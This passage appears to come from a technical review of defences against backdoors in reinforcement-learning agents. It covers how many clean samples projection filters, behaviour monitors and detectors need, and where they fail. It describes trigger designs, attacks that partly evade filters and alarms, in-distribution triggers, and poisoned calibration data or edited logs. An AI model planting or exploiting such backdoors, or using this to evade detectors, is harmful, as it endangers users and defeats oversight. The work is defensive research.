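The factor d is unnecessary, because the proof needs only the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces but bounds it by combining all d angles. Yu, Wang and Samworth remark that the classical theorem also holds when both sides use the largest error instead of the combined one. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states the version Bharti and colleagues could have used, in which the sine of the largest angle is at most 2‖Σₙ − Σ‖/δ*. Bharti and colleagues kept about 20,000 directions in their Breakout experiment, so this change alone would cut the required number of clean interactions about 20,000-fold. An identity in *Minimax sparse principal subspace estimation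 in high dimensions* (Vu and Lei, 2012) also removes the √2 in their conversion, but that only changes the constant.

D can often shrink as well. Koltchinskii and Lounici show that for Gaussian data, meaning data that follows a bell curve in every direction, the average covariance error depends on the effective rank,

r = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)/λ₁

which is the total variance divided by the largest. They prove upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant, so r is the right measure of dimension for this step. It equals D when the variance is the same in every direction, and *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (2017) points out that it can be far smaller when the variances fall quickly. Uddin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Their 160 coordinates have a total variance of 160, and the top four directions hold 117.5 of it. The largest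 variance is therefore at least 29.4 and the effective rank at most 5.4, about a thirtieth of D.

A defender may need a lot of data even when the effective rank is low. The rank is low when a few directions have most of the variance, which makes ‖Σ‖ large, and the theorem's sample requirement includes a factor of ‖Σ‖²/δ*². If the weakest kept direction had variance equal to Bharti and colleagues' Atari threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ and the strongest had variance 1, this factor would be at least 10²⁰.

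The ratio is probably the loosest part of the theorem. For a class of estimators that exploit sparsity, Vu and Lei show that the difficulty depends on λ₁λ_{d+1}/δ*², which they call the effective noise variance. In the three-coordinate example it is about 0.04, while ‖Σ‖²/δ*² is about 16. The two differ because the strongest direction has a large variance, and so a large absolute error, but most of that error doesn't tilt the subspace. The subspace tilts because of a spurious correlation between a kept direction and a discarded one, which must be small if clean states hardly vary in the discarded direction.

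Wahl (2020), in *Lower bounds for invariant statistical models with applications to principal component analysis*, gives a limit on what any method can achieve. Suppose the states are Gaussian, the d kept directions all have variance λ_d, and the D−d discarded ones all have variance λ_{d+1}. Then for every estimator there is some orientation of the subspace for which the average squared error, summed over all the angles, is at least a constant times

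d(D−d)/n · λ_d λ_{d+1}/δ*²

until it reaches a ceiling set by the smaller of d and D−d. Ordinary estimation from the covariance matrix achieves this rate up to a constant. So the growth with dimension and the inverse square of the eigengap are real for this problem, although the factor d here comes from summing the angles, while the defence depends only on the largest.

Wahl also gives the exact error of the ordinary estimate for large n. For the three-coordinate example, his formula gives a typical tilt with a sine of 0.113/√n. Multiplying this by BL/(1−γ)², which is about 219, gives the typical estimation error, which would fall to 1 with roughly 600 states. A guarantee with 95% confidence would take a few times more states, compared with the 75 million times C that the theorem requires.

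If clean states don't vary in the discarded directions, both Wahl's lower bound and the exact error are zero. Every clean state then lies in the safe subspace, and any d linearly independent states determine it. In Boxing, where the trigger sat in an unused byte of memory and the safe subspace had 24 dimensions, 24 such states would be enough, but the theorem would still require billions at γ = 0.99.

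Vu and Lei's estimator needs even fewer clean interactions when only a few coordinates contribute to the safe subspace, as when most pixels on a screen never change. The number needed then depends on the total dimension only through its logarithm. But the estimator has to solve an optimisation problem for which they knew of no efficient exact algorithm.

There appears to be no published lower bound on the number of clean interactions the defence itself needs. Wahl's result doesn't supply one, because a tilted subspace does no harm if the tilt lets none of the trigger through, or if the part that gets through doesn't affect the policy's actions. A defender might also protect the policy without estimating a subspace.

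None of these refinements changes the horizon factors, and in some environments those factors are accurate. Suppose a car earns 1 at every step until it crashes and nothing afterwards, and the leaked part of the trigger makes it crash with probability 0.001 per step. With γ = 0.99, its value drops from 100 to about 91. Multiplying the crash probability by the square of the effective horizon gives a predicted loss of 10, which is nearly right. The fourth power could shrink if mistakes were recoverable. If a wrong action never reduced later reward by more than some fixed amount R, R would replace one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the estimation error. The number of clean states needed to keep the error within a fixed share of the maximum value would then no longer depend on the horizon.

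## How few clean samples have been enough in experiments?

Bharti and colleagues tried sample sizes from 1 to 24 clean states for the Boxing game, where the theorem requires billions, and the backdoored agent regained its normal score within that range. For Breakout, they tried between 2,048 and 36,864. Uddin and colleagues, who apply the same kind of filter to mobile-network data, report full recovery with a calibration run of size 8.

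### The Atari tests

In Boxing, the agent reads 32 numbers, eight bytes of the game's memory from each of the last four time steps, and picks one of 18 moves and punches. Acting as the attacker, Bharti and colleagues trained the policy to earn as little as possible when the trigger was present. The trigger writes 255 into an unused byte, and the agent then walks up to its opponent and takes the blows without fighting back. In Breakout, the trigger is a small square in the top left of the playing area. It makes the paddle stop moving, so the agent quickly runs out of lives.

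| | Boxing | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a state (D) | 32 | 28,224 |
| Directions kept (d) | 24 | about 20,000 |
| Trigger | one unused byte set to 255 | square of 6 × 6 pixels |
| Clean states tried (n) | 1 to 24 | 2,048 to 36,864 |
| Theorem's n for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, other constants 1 | 3.2 billion | 2.8 trillion |

Bharti and colleagues report the scores only as plots. In both games, the sanitised policy's score with triggers rises with the number of clean states until it matches the original policy's score without triggers. Each point averages four trials of five episodes each. The largest samples are roughly a hundred million times smaller than the sample sizes given by the theorem, and the gap is wider if d takes its actual value instead of 1.

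The score drops at small n because n states span at most n directions. With 12 Boxing states, the filter can keep at most 12 of the 24 directions in which the game varies, and it erases the rest. In Breakout, any calibration run of fewer than about 20,000 states has the same effect. In a separate test that supports this explanation, Bharti and colleagues used plenty of states (40 for Boxing and 32,768 for Breakout) but deliberately kept too few directions, and the score fell. It also fell when they kept too many.

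In Boxing, the projection removes the trigger completely even when n is 1. The unused byte is zero in every clean state, so it is also zero in every direction the filter learns from those states. With so little data, however, the agent loses most of the information about what is happening in the ring. The Boxing result therefore shows how many clean states the filter needs to preserve that information, but gives little evidence of how many it needs to block a trigger.

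The Breakout result is less encouraging about how much play the defence needs. The method takes one state per episode, so 36,864 states require 36,864 games. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 games in about 14 minutes, so on their hardware this would take more than eight hours. Taking several correlated states from each game would shorten this, but it would still hardly be the small number of interactions that Bharti and colleagues promise in their abstract. A real car could not collect 36,864 separate drives.

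In their timing test, Yu and colleagues gave the method ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, for a total of at most 20,000 states. Consecutive Breakout states share three of their four screen images, so the number of distinct directions was probably well below the 20,000 or so that the filter needs.

### Recovery from a calibration run of size 8

Uddin and colleagues' system, ORAN-DEFEND, protects a small neural network that takes 160 measurements as input and chooses between two actions, one that maintains service quality and one that degrades it. They use 16,482 recorded windows from the Colosseum O-RAN dataset. By default, they estimate the safe subspace from 2,048 clean states, keep 20 directions and test each condition over 80 episodes of 50 steps.

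They plant backdoors with four methods from earlier work:

- TrojDRL alters the observations and rewards in about half of the training episodes.
- SleeperNets triggers one continuous stretch of an episode and reshapes the stored rewards.
- BadRL poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most.
- Q-Incept adds invented experiences to the stored training data.

All four attacks start from the same distortion, which lowers the bitrate and raises the error rate to make the connection look worse. Uddin and colleagues then remove the part of the distortion that lies in the safe subspace, so the theorem's main assumption holds by construction. Without this step, the filter restored little of the return in three of the four attacks. With it, recovery, the share of the lost return that the filter restores, was 100% for all four. In one attack, the trigger cut the return from 0.170 to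 −4.646, and the filter brought it back to 0.167.

They then reduced the calibration run in steps from 2,048 to 8, still requesting 20 directions, and report that recovery stayed at 100%. With every other constant set to 1, the theorem would require 16 billion states.

Uddin and colleagues define n as a number of states in some places and a number of episodes in others, so it is unclear whether n = 8 means eight states or eight episodes. Eight episodes of 50 steps would supply up to 400 states, which is a small calibration run but not an extraordinarily small one.

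If n counts states, the filter cannot have kept 20 directions. Once their average is subtracted, the eight states sum to zero, so they span at most seven directions. In a separate test with 2,048 states, the return was stable only when the filter kept about ten directions or more, so full recovery with seven would be surprising.

The alarm would also stop working. Eight states that span seven directions lie entirely within the subspace computed from them, so the projection removes nothing from them. The alarm threshold is set from the lengths of the removed parts, so it would be zero, and practically every new observation would set off the alarm. Uddin and colleagues report recovery for n = 8, but not the alarm's accuracy.

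A more serious problem is that the correct action seems to be the same in every state. The reward is the change in service quality minus a fixed penalty whenever the agent takes the harmful action. Uddin and colleagues do not state that the other action is always right, but their own figures point that way. They ran the attack with penalties of 0, 0.06 and 0.12:

| Penalty | Return under attack | Drop compared with no penalty | Penalty summed over 50 discounted steps |
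|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.16 | – | – |
| 0.06 | −2.54 | 2.38 | 2.37 |
| 0.12 | −4.91 | 4.75 | 4.74 |

The last column shows the total penalty for an agent that takes the harmful action at every step, with γ = 0.99. It matches the measured drop almost exactly. Without the penalty, the attack leaves the return close to zero, which is about the value Uddin and colleagues give for a healthy run. So nearly all the damage in this experiment comes from the penalty, and a policy that ignored its input and always chose the nominal action would avoid the penalty completely.

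The filter's task is therefore easy, because it only has to keep the policy from choosing the harmful action and need not preserve what the network is doing. A cruder filter that replaced every observation with the average clean state would probably do this too, but Uddin and colleagues do not report that comparison. The task is not completely trivial, since the unstable returns below ten directions suggest that a very coarse projection can still make the policy choose the wrong action. But a car has to brake in some states and accelerate in others, so success in this setting gives no reason to think that eight drives, let alone eight images, would be enough for it.

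Uddin and colleagues also do not say whether they recomputed the trigger for each smaller calibration run. If they did, the trigger was always perpendicular to the estimated subspace, so the filter would have removed it however bad the estimate was.

### What other defences ask for

Defences that model how the agent behaves, or how its environment changes, use more clean data than the projection does. In *Recover Triggered States*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict the next state from the previous state and action. If the observed state is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead. They used 50,000 clean samples for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. By their estimate, training a Hopper agent from recorded data takes 10 to 20 million samples, so the defence used at most half a percent of that amount.

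They also found that much depends on how the defender uses the samples. They trained one version of the network only to predict the state, and another to predict a state on which the policy would also take the right action. The robot's policy scored 2,994 without triggers.

| Defence | One triggered step in every 20 | Two consecutive triggered steps in every 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 998 | 64 |
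| Predicts the state | 2,214 | 679 |
| Predicts the state and matches the action | 3,113 | 3,085 |

With the same amount of clean data, one training objective gave a return of 679 under the harder attack and another gave 3,085. The network trained with the second objective predicted the state less accurately, with an average error of 0.63 compared with 0.41, but its predictions led the policy to choose actions closer to the right ones. Chen and colleagues tested only this sample size, and only attacks that left at least 18 of every 20 steps untouched. Under a continuous attack, the network would have to predict from its own predictions, and its errors would build up.

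In their timing test, Yu and colleagues calibrated their defence, BehaviorGuard, on 1,000 clean episodes in 19 minutes. BehaviorGuard records the probability the policy gives to each action during clean runs, then scores each new step by how many standard deviations these probabilities are from their clean averages. When the score stays above the clean 95th percentile for five steps in a row, the defence replaces the policy's action half the time with the most common action at that point in the clean runs. This raised the policy's Breakout score with triggers present from 33 to 518. The original policy scored 445 without triggers.

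A method of this kind is hard to calibrate with only ten clean episodes. The defender judges whether a whole episode looks suspicious by comparing its score with the 95th percentile of scores from clean episodes, and with ten episodes that percentile is essentially the highest score seen. Yu and colleagues also warn that the defender may have to recalibrate when the policy or its opponents change.

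*PolicyGuard* uses the second-most data of the defences whose sample sizes appear here. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to 20,000 clean episodes of up to 200 steps. The model predicts the final reward, and the defence flags steps where the uncertainty is unusually high. Because the model needs complete episodes, the defence fills in the rest of an unfinished one with endings from recorded clean episodes. Accuracy dropped noticeably with fewer than 64 such endings. The researchers also tested different numbers of training episodes and chose 20,000 as the best balance between accuracy and the resources required. The method handles triggers that consist of an opponent's moves, which the projection cannot.

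Guo and colleagues' defender needs an environment instead of a stored dataset. They train a new opponent in it for each of several random seeds. This requirement is easier to meet in a simulated game than on a physical system, where every failed attempt to find a trigger takes time and may damage equipment.

Wang and colleagues report the size of the clean set for their classifier defence as 10% of the training set, and Xu and colleagues report 2% for theirs. These percentages are hard to compare with counts of states, because 2% of a training set is 1,000 images if the set has 50,000 and 20,000 if it has a million. The images also need correct labels because the defender trains on them, whereas the states in a calibration run need no labels.

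| Defence | Clean data used | Maximum number of steps | Smaller amounts tried? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, Boxing (Bharti and colleagues) | up to 24 states, one per episode | – | yes, down to 1 |
| Projection, Breakout (Bharti and colleagues) | up to 36,864 states, one per episode | – | yes, down to 2,048 |
| ORAN-DEFEND (Uddin and colleagues) | 2,048 states | – | yes, down to 8 states or episodes |
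| State prediction (Chen and colleagues) | 50,000 samples | 50,000 | no |
| BehaviorGuard (Yu and colleagues) | 1,000 episodes | 2 million | no |
| BIRD, as run by Yu and colleagues | 1,000 episodes | 2 million | no |
| SHINE, as run by Yu and colleagues | 10,000 episodes | 20 million | no |
| *PolicyGuard* | 20,000 episodes | 4 million | yes, 20,000 chosen as a compromise |
| Trained opponents (Guo and colleagues) | no stored set, but an environment with rewards | – | – |
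| Retraining (Wang and colleagues) | 10% of the training images | – | – |
| Detector of backdoored models (Xu and colleagues) | a set 2% of the size of the training set | – | – |

The step counts are upper limits, since many episodes end early.

### Why so few can be enough

The theorem must hold for every trigger its assumptions allow, including one aimed where the defender's estimate is weakest. But the experiments use a fixed trigger that the researchers chose before they built the filter or, in ORAN-DEFEND, designed to be perpendicular to the safe subspace. A filter built from very few states also lets very little through. If a trigger pointed in a random direction in a 160-dimensional space, a filter with seven directions would pass on average 7/160 of the trigger's squared length, or about a fifth of its length. Against such a trigger, a shortage of clean data damages ordinary performance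 well before it weakens the protection.

Changes that get through may also have no effect on what the policy does. The proof assumes that every small change in the input alters the policy's output at the fastest rate the Lipschitz condition allows. But a policy that takes its top-scoring action behaves the same until the change is large enough to make another action score higher. The results from Chen and colleagues also show that a smaller error in the input doesn't always mean better protection, since the less accurate predictions of the state protected the robot better.

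The theorem also assumes that one wrong action can lose the agent all the reward it would have earned later. In ORAN-DEFEND's test, a wrong action reduces the reward by roughly the penalty of 0.12 and has little or no effect on later rewards. For the infinite horizon at γ = 0.99, the theorem multiplies a possible later loss of 100 by an effective 100 steps, which gives 10,000. For ORAN-DEFEND, the product is 0.12 times 39.5, the discounted number of steps in an episode, or 4.74. The required number of states, n, grows with the square of this product, so it falls from 16 billion to about 3,600, with the other constants still at 1 and an accepted error of 1. The small effect of a wrong action therefore explains most of the gap between the theorem and the default calibration run of 2,048 states.

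Finally, the theorem limits the probability that a calibration run fails, but the experiments measure an average. Bharti and colleagues ran four trials for each sample size. Even if each trial used a new calibration run and all four succeeded, the results would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability as high as 53%. Showing at the same confidence level that fewer than 5% of calibration runs fail would take 59 successes in a row.

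A defender can check part of this without knowing the trigger. She can drive the car in the enclosed facility with the filter on, compare its performance with the unfiltered policy's, and add calibration episodes until the difference stops shrinking. This test measures whether the filter preserves what the policy needs for ordinary driving, but not how much of a trigger would get through, because the facility contains no trigger.

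## What can a clean reference miss even when it is perfectly clean?

Even if the enclosed facility is free of stickers and the driver can collect as many images there as she likes, her reference will be of little use against a trigger that resembles something the camera normally sees. It may also mislead her when she drives somewhere that looks different from the facility.

### Triggers made from ordinary parts of the scene

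*Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of trigger. A simple trigger is a pattern that appears in no observation the environment can produce, such as a greyed-out corner of the screen. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern that appears in some of the observations the environment can produce. In Breakout, it could be one combination of ball position, speed and direction.

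The test environment, Parameterized LavaWorld, is a grid that an agent crosses to reach a green square without stepping in lava. Each layout has a river of lava with a gap in it and an extra row of three lava squares. When the extra row forms a cross or a T with the river, the backdoored agent walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without this pattern, and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes where it saw one. The game can produce this layout by itself, so nobody has to tamper with the observation.

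Vyas and colleagues tested the projection against a trigger of this kind in Breakout, a single missing tile in the wall that the player knocks down. The projection had raised the agent's score above its normal level when the trigger was a white square in the corner, but it didn't improve the score against the missing tile at any sample size they tried. They then fixed the sample at 32,768 states and varied the number of directions kept. The score hardly changed, apart from a slight rise beyond 25,000 directions. Better removal of the trigger can't explain that rise, because the projection removes less as it keeps more directions, and removes nothing when it keeps all 28,224.

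The defence probably fails here because tiles disappear throughout any normal game. A tile's pixels therefore vary across clean states, so the safe subspace includes the direction in which that tile vanishes. Projecting onto the subspace leaves any trigger f inside it unchanged (Pf = f), so the policy receives Ps + f. Collecting more clean states makes the estimate of the subspace more accurate, and an accurate estimate preserves the trigger.

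Vyas and colleagues add that the game's mechanics make their missing tile practically impossible in real play. It would then be a simple trigger by Ashcraft and Karra's definition, but the filter still passes it because a subspace built from clean states can also contain states that clean play never produces. Suppose tile A can disappear only after tile B. Clean play then includes states with only B missing and states with both missing, and subtracting one from the other gives the direction in which A alone disappears. The filter therefore also passes a state with only A missing, although no game produces it.

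### How much of a trigger the filter removes

In their main test, Uddin and colleagues confined the trigger to the discarded directions. They also ran the test without that restriction and measured how much of each trigger lay outside the safe subspace:

η = ‖P⊥Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the change that the trigger makes to the observation, and P⊥Δ is the part of that change in the discarded directions. η is a ratio of lengths, although Uddin and colleagues call it an energy fraction, and energy usually means squared length. By Pythagoras, the part of Δ that the filter keeps has √(1 − η²) times the length of Δ, which gives the third column of the table.

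| Attack | Share outside the safe subspace (η) | Share of length surviving the filter | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 74% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93% | 0.0% |

An η of 67.4% sounds as if the filter removes two thirds of the trigger, but nearly three quarters of its length remains.

A trigger pointing in a random direction would have an η of about 94%, because the filter discards 140 of the 160 directions. These triggers have a lower η because they imitate a bad connection. Real connections often go bad, so clean states presumably vary a good deal in the same way. BadRL's trigger alters only a few of the readings, which is a rarer pattern.

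Uddin and colleagues conclude that η is the sole predictor of recovery, but four attacks are weak evidence for that. Each attack has its own policy, so η is not the only thing that differs between them. A more controlled test would keep one policy and gradually rotate a single trigger into the safe subspace. The paper also gives two recovery figures for SleeperNets, 22.1% in this comparison and 7.5% in another. Uddin and colleagues suggest that network operators use η to measure how well the defence covers them, but an operator has to know the trigger to compute it.

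The alarm, which measures the length of the removed part, fails on the same triggers. With triggers confined to the discarded directions, its AUC was 98% to 100%. Without that restriction, the AUC fell to 62% for SleeperNets, 53% for TrojDRL and 52% for Q-Incept, the last two little better than guessing. Most of the change these triggers make is inside the safe subspace, which the alarm does not measure.

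For TrojDRL, the removed part was on average shorter with the trigger than without it. To see how this can happen, let r be the removed part of a clean observation, and compare average squared lengths:

average ‖r + P⊥Δ‖² = average ‖r‖² + 2 · average (r · P⊥Δ) + average ‖P⊥Δ‖²

The last term is never negative, so the total can fall only if the middle term is negative enough to outweigh it. That happens when the attack cancels irregularities already in the readings. A fixed trigger couldn't do this, because r averages to zero over clean states, but this attack changes the readings by an amount that depends on their original values. In the earlier three-coordinate example, an attack might turn (2, −1, 0.1) into (−2, −1, 0). The state has moved by about 4 units, but the removed part has shrunk from 0.1 to 0, so the alarm would score the triggered state as more normal than the clean one.

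### What nonlinear models add

Uddin and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on clean windows only. It compresses the 160 readings to 24 numbers, and the policy acts on its reconstruction. Against the unrestricted triggers, it recovered 100% of the lost return for TrojDRL and BadRL, 96.0% for Q-Incept and 94.7% for SleeperNets. The clean data therefore contained information that the projection could not use. If clean states lie on a ring, for instance, an autoencoder can learn the ring, but the smallest subspace that contains them is the whole plane, including the empty middle.

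As with the projection, full recovery in this test is only weak evidence of recovery on harder decisions, because one action seems to be correct in every state.

Their other nonlinear model is a small classifier that separates clean windows from triggered ones, using features such as ratios between readings. In cross-validation, training on some episodes and testing on others, its AUC was 100% for all four attacks. This shows that triggered windows differ measurably from clean ones, but such a classifier needs labelled examples of both classes, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger has only clean examples. Even if the classifier were trained on one attack and tested on another, the triggers would be similar, because all four attacks share one underlying distortion. The autoencoder is a better guide to what a defender could achieve with clean data alone.

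No filter of either kind can remove a trigger that is truly in Ω, because a filter that leaves every clean state unchanged also leaves unchanged any triggered observation identical to a clean state, such as a lava cross. The calibration run may not reveal the trigger either. If chance produces the pattern in one episode in 100,000, a run of 10,000 episodes has about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the pattern appears and the agent misbehaves, the defender might not notice, because the LavaWorld agents that Vyas and colleagues trained failed in about 5% of ordinary episodes anyway.

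Statistical tests of the input have the same weakness. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that triggered inputs may overlap substantially with clean ones, so looking for unusual inputs is not enough in general. It describes a test that measures how far an input's internal representation lies from clean validation data. The test guarantees a limit on false alarms, but that guarantee covers only clean inputs. If triggered inputs received the same scores as clean ones, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would detect 1% of the triggered inputs.

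### Looking inside the policy

A policy that acts differently when a trigger is present must compute something different. Vyas and colleagues therefore monitor the policy's neurons instead of its input. They tested this in LavaWorld, with the cross as the trigger. They recorded the activation levels of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and used these to set a normal range, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. The detector counts the activations outside this range and flags an episode if there are too many. The best version detected 92% of triggered episodes and raised false alarms on 3% of clean ones.

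That version was the best of 720, from nine pairs of percentiles with 80 thresholds each. A defender has no triggered episodes to use in picking the best one, so she would have to set the threshold by the false-alarm rate she can accept, and might detect somewhat less. The choice of percentiles seems to matter less, because most of the nine pairs gave an AUC above 95%.

The alarm is less useful when attacks are rare. If one episode in 1,000 contains a trigger, about 97% of alarms will be false. Vyas and colleagues suggest that an alarm could hand control to a human driver. The driver would then take over unnecessarily in about one episode in 33.

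The method also needs access to the network's neurons, which a buyer with a sealed file doesn't have. Vyas and colleagues showed the projection failing in Breakout and their own detector working in LavaWorld, so they didn't compare the two defences on the same trigger. They also didn't test an attacker who trains the policy to keep its activations within the normal range.

### When the clean data comes from somewhere else

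More data from the facility also won't help if the road differs from the facility. In the three-coordinate example, the third coordinate has a variance of 0.01 in the calibration run. Suppose that run took place in dry weather, and that the variance is 1 in rain. The filter still sets this coordinate to zero, so with L = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the bound on the approximation error rises from 4 to 40, when the maximum possible value is 10. If the coordinate follows a bell curve, the alarm's threshold, the 99th percentile of the clean lengths, is about 0.26, and roughly 80% of ordinary rainy states would exceed it.

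Defences based on normal behaviour also need their reference to match the environment they run in. Yu and colleagues assume that their record of normal actions stays valid in similarly configured environments. Their defence selects replacement actions by step number, regardless of the current state, which makes sense only if episodes unfold in much the same way.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, measured how much a mismatch between reference and training data harms the purification of image classifiers. Before training models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they set aside 5% of the training images as a reference set that has the same distribution as the rest but that the models never saw. They compared this set with equally large sets of synthetic images from generative models and external images scaled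 down from ImageNet, another collection. All the sets are free of poison. The table shows accuracy on clean images after each defence has treated a model with a BadNets backdoor. The last column uses external images that they first adjusted with their proposed remedy.

| Defence | Reserved | Synthetic | External | External, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.0% | 88.4% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
| NPD | 87.9% | 87.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
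| Plain retraining | 88.7% | 86.2% | 76.4% | 85.1% |
| FT-SAM | 90.2% | 87.8% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| FST | 86.5% | 85.0% | 77.6% | 84.4% |
| SAU | 86.8% | 88.5% | 79.9% | 84.0% |

Every defence lost some accuracy with external images, and plain retraining lost 12 percentage points. ANP and NPD, which change few of the network's parameters, lost less than most of the others. Synthetic images did much less harm, and SAU did better with them than with the reserved images.

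In this experiment, out-of-distribution data harmed almost entirely ordinary accuracy, although Wei and colleagues write that it significantly degrades defensive performance. The attack success rate stayed below 3.3% for every defence with every dataset. With external images it was at most 1.7%, so the defences removed the backdoor about as well with these images as with the reserved ones. The Blended attack, which mixes its trigger faintly into the image, was harder to remove and still succeeded 10.07% of the time after FT-SAM was used with external images.

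Unfamiliar images can even help remove a backdoor. Wei and colleagues also tested clean images from the model's own training set. These preserved accuracy best, but plain retraining on them removed the Blended backdoor less well than retraining on images the model had not seen. They attribute this to unfamiliar images pushing the network's weights further from the backdoored starting point. That would weaken both the backdoor and useful knowledge, which fits the accuracy figures for external images.

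*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, calls access to clean training data unrealistic and recommends using other samples from the same distribution instead. The reserved images are such samples, and they work well, but the large losses begin when the defender has to use images from another source.

In an earlier and more favourable result, *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) reported that unlabelled images, including out-of-distribution ones, could remove six kinds of backdoor with negligible loss of accuracy. That method trains a network to imitate the suspect model's outputs, whereas plain retraining uses the labels that come with the images. Imitation may preserve more of what the model has learned, which could explain part of the difference, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

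### Adjusting the data to fit the model

The remedy that Wei and colleagues propose is called Guided Input Calibration. For each clean image x with correct label y, it searches for a small change ε that makes the suspect model more confident in that label:

minimise ℓ(f(x + ε), y), with no entry of ε larger than 0.1

where f is the suspect model and ℓ its classification error. A model tends to be most confident on images like those it trained on, so raising its confidence should move x towards the training distribution. The defender needs no training images for this.

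The adjustment raised accuracy for all six defences with every type of clean data. With external images, it restored 8.6 of the 12.3 points that plain retraining had lost. The attack success rate fell by up to 1.5 points in some cases and rose by up to 1.0 in others. A large mismatch still hurt accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, FT-SAM with synthetic images left a model with 15.39% accuracy, which the adjustment raised to only 39.62%.

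A defender who uses a suspect model as the guide could poison her own reference. If an image's correct label is the attacker's target, adding the trigger is one way to raise the model's confidence. The limit on ε is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the adjusted images show no signs of poisoning.

Their theorem gives less reassurance. For a two-class model, it compares the internal features of an adjusted image with those of a training image that the model classifies with the same confidence p:

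squared distance ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) · (log((1 − p)/p))²

where M is the greatest length a feature vector can have and W holds the weights of the final layer. At p = 0.5 the bound is 4M², which is the largest squared distance possible anyway. It tightens as confidence grows, but the training images of a backdoored model include poisoned ones, and nothing in the theorem prevents the matching image from being one of those.

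### Detectors on unfamiliar tasks

Mismatch can do more harm to a detector than to a repair method, because a detector looks for departures from the reference and may flag a new task as one. *TMT* (2026) tests this on robots whose policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers fitted the same detectors twice, once on clean runs of all the tasks and once on clean runs of only three, and tested the second version on other tasks. In GoBA, the attack shown here, a particular object in the scene redirects the robot towards a goal the attacker has chosen.

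| Detector | All tasks: detected | All tasks: false alarms | Unseen tasks: detected | Unseen tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 85.8% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 37.4% |
| LogpZO | 99.6% | 11.6% | 0.3% | 41.4% |
| STRIP | 80.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| ReDiffuser | 69.0% | 4.4% | 15.1% | 0.3% |
| TMT | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% |

RND measures how unfamiliar the robot's state is. On unseen tasks its AUC fell from 97.2% to 18.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually gave clean runs higher suspicion scores than triggered ones. Lowering the alarm threshold would not have fixed this, and more runs of the same three tasks probably wouldn't have either.

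Only some of the detectors were better at catching a more blatant attack, BadVLA, which simply makes the robot fail. On unseen tasks, ReDiffuser still detected every triggered run, with 4% false alarms, but RND's detection rate fell from 99.2% to 1.4% and LogpZO's from 100% to zero. Several detectors did better on a real robot arm, where the researchers fitted them on two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others. RND detected every GoBA run there without a false alarm, perhaps because the tasks were so similar.

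Detectors that inspect whole models can face the same problem. *ArcGen* (2025) trained one on ten ImageNet classes that did not overlap with the suspect models' classes. Its AUC was up to 14% higher than that of Xu and colleagues' detector under the same mismatch.

TMT, the detector that held up best on unseen robot tasks, has two parts. The first checks whether the data entering the network resembles clean data, and the second predicts how that data should change from one layer to the next. In an attack that makes the robot open its gripper, the first part alone detected 15.2% of triggered runs on unseen tasks, and the second alone detected 73.6%. But the second part monitors only one pair of layers, and TMT chooses that pair after catching a triggered run on a familiar task. An attack therefore has to occur first, although no one has to label it as malicious. Most of TMT's success on unseen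 tasks thus depends on information that was not in the clean reference.

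## What goes wrong when the trusted test run itself contains triggers?

If some images from the driver's calibration run show a sticker, the filter may treat the sticker as part of normal driving. The safe subspace then includes the sticker's direction, so the projection does not remove the sticker. Because the defender keeps a fixed number of directions, the sticker's direction also replaces one along which real states vary. In the earlier example with three coordinates, this happens once about 4% of the calibration states contain the trigger.

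### How triggers get into the test run

The attacker may have access to the test environment. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that attacker and defender can both enter the agent's environment, and that the defender can't tell whether, when or where a trigger appears. The paper argues that it is fairly easy to hold back clean images for testing a classifier, but that a clean environment for a self-driving car would require a simulator of real roads and traffic. Most users would need a specialist to build one, and once the specialist releases it, attackers can use it too. An enclosed test facility partly addresses this problem because it keeps strangers out, but it doesn't exclude a supplier who helps run the test.

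Restricting access to the test environment doesn't help in the competitive games that Guo and colleagues study, because any opponent the defender doesn't control could play the trigger moves during a calibration match.

Instead of running a test, the defender may calibrate on recordings. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating normal behaviour from a limited number of offline runs or from "historical execution logs". An attacker may have been active while the system recorded those logs, or the vendor who supplies them may have edited them. *BAFFLE* (2022) shows that recorded episodes can carry backdoors into the agents that others train on them. In its simulated robot tasks, the trigger is a change to the velocity reading of one body part, which would be hard to spot in a column of numbers. Adding random noise to the readings didn't disable the triggers, and improved the triggered agents' performance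 by only 0.6% on average across four tasks.

For a car, edited logs are probably more dangerous than live triggers. A backdoored policy misbehaves when it sees the trigger in a live test, and repeated crashes inside the facility will make the driver suspicious. If someone instead adds the trigger to the recorded observations after the run, the log still shows good driving. A live trigger is harder to notice when the harm is mild or delayed, such as a control program slightly slowing a phone network.

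### Simulators that plant backdoors

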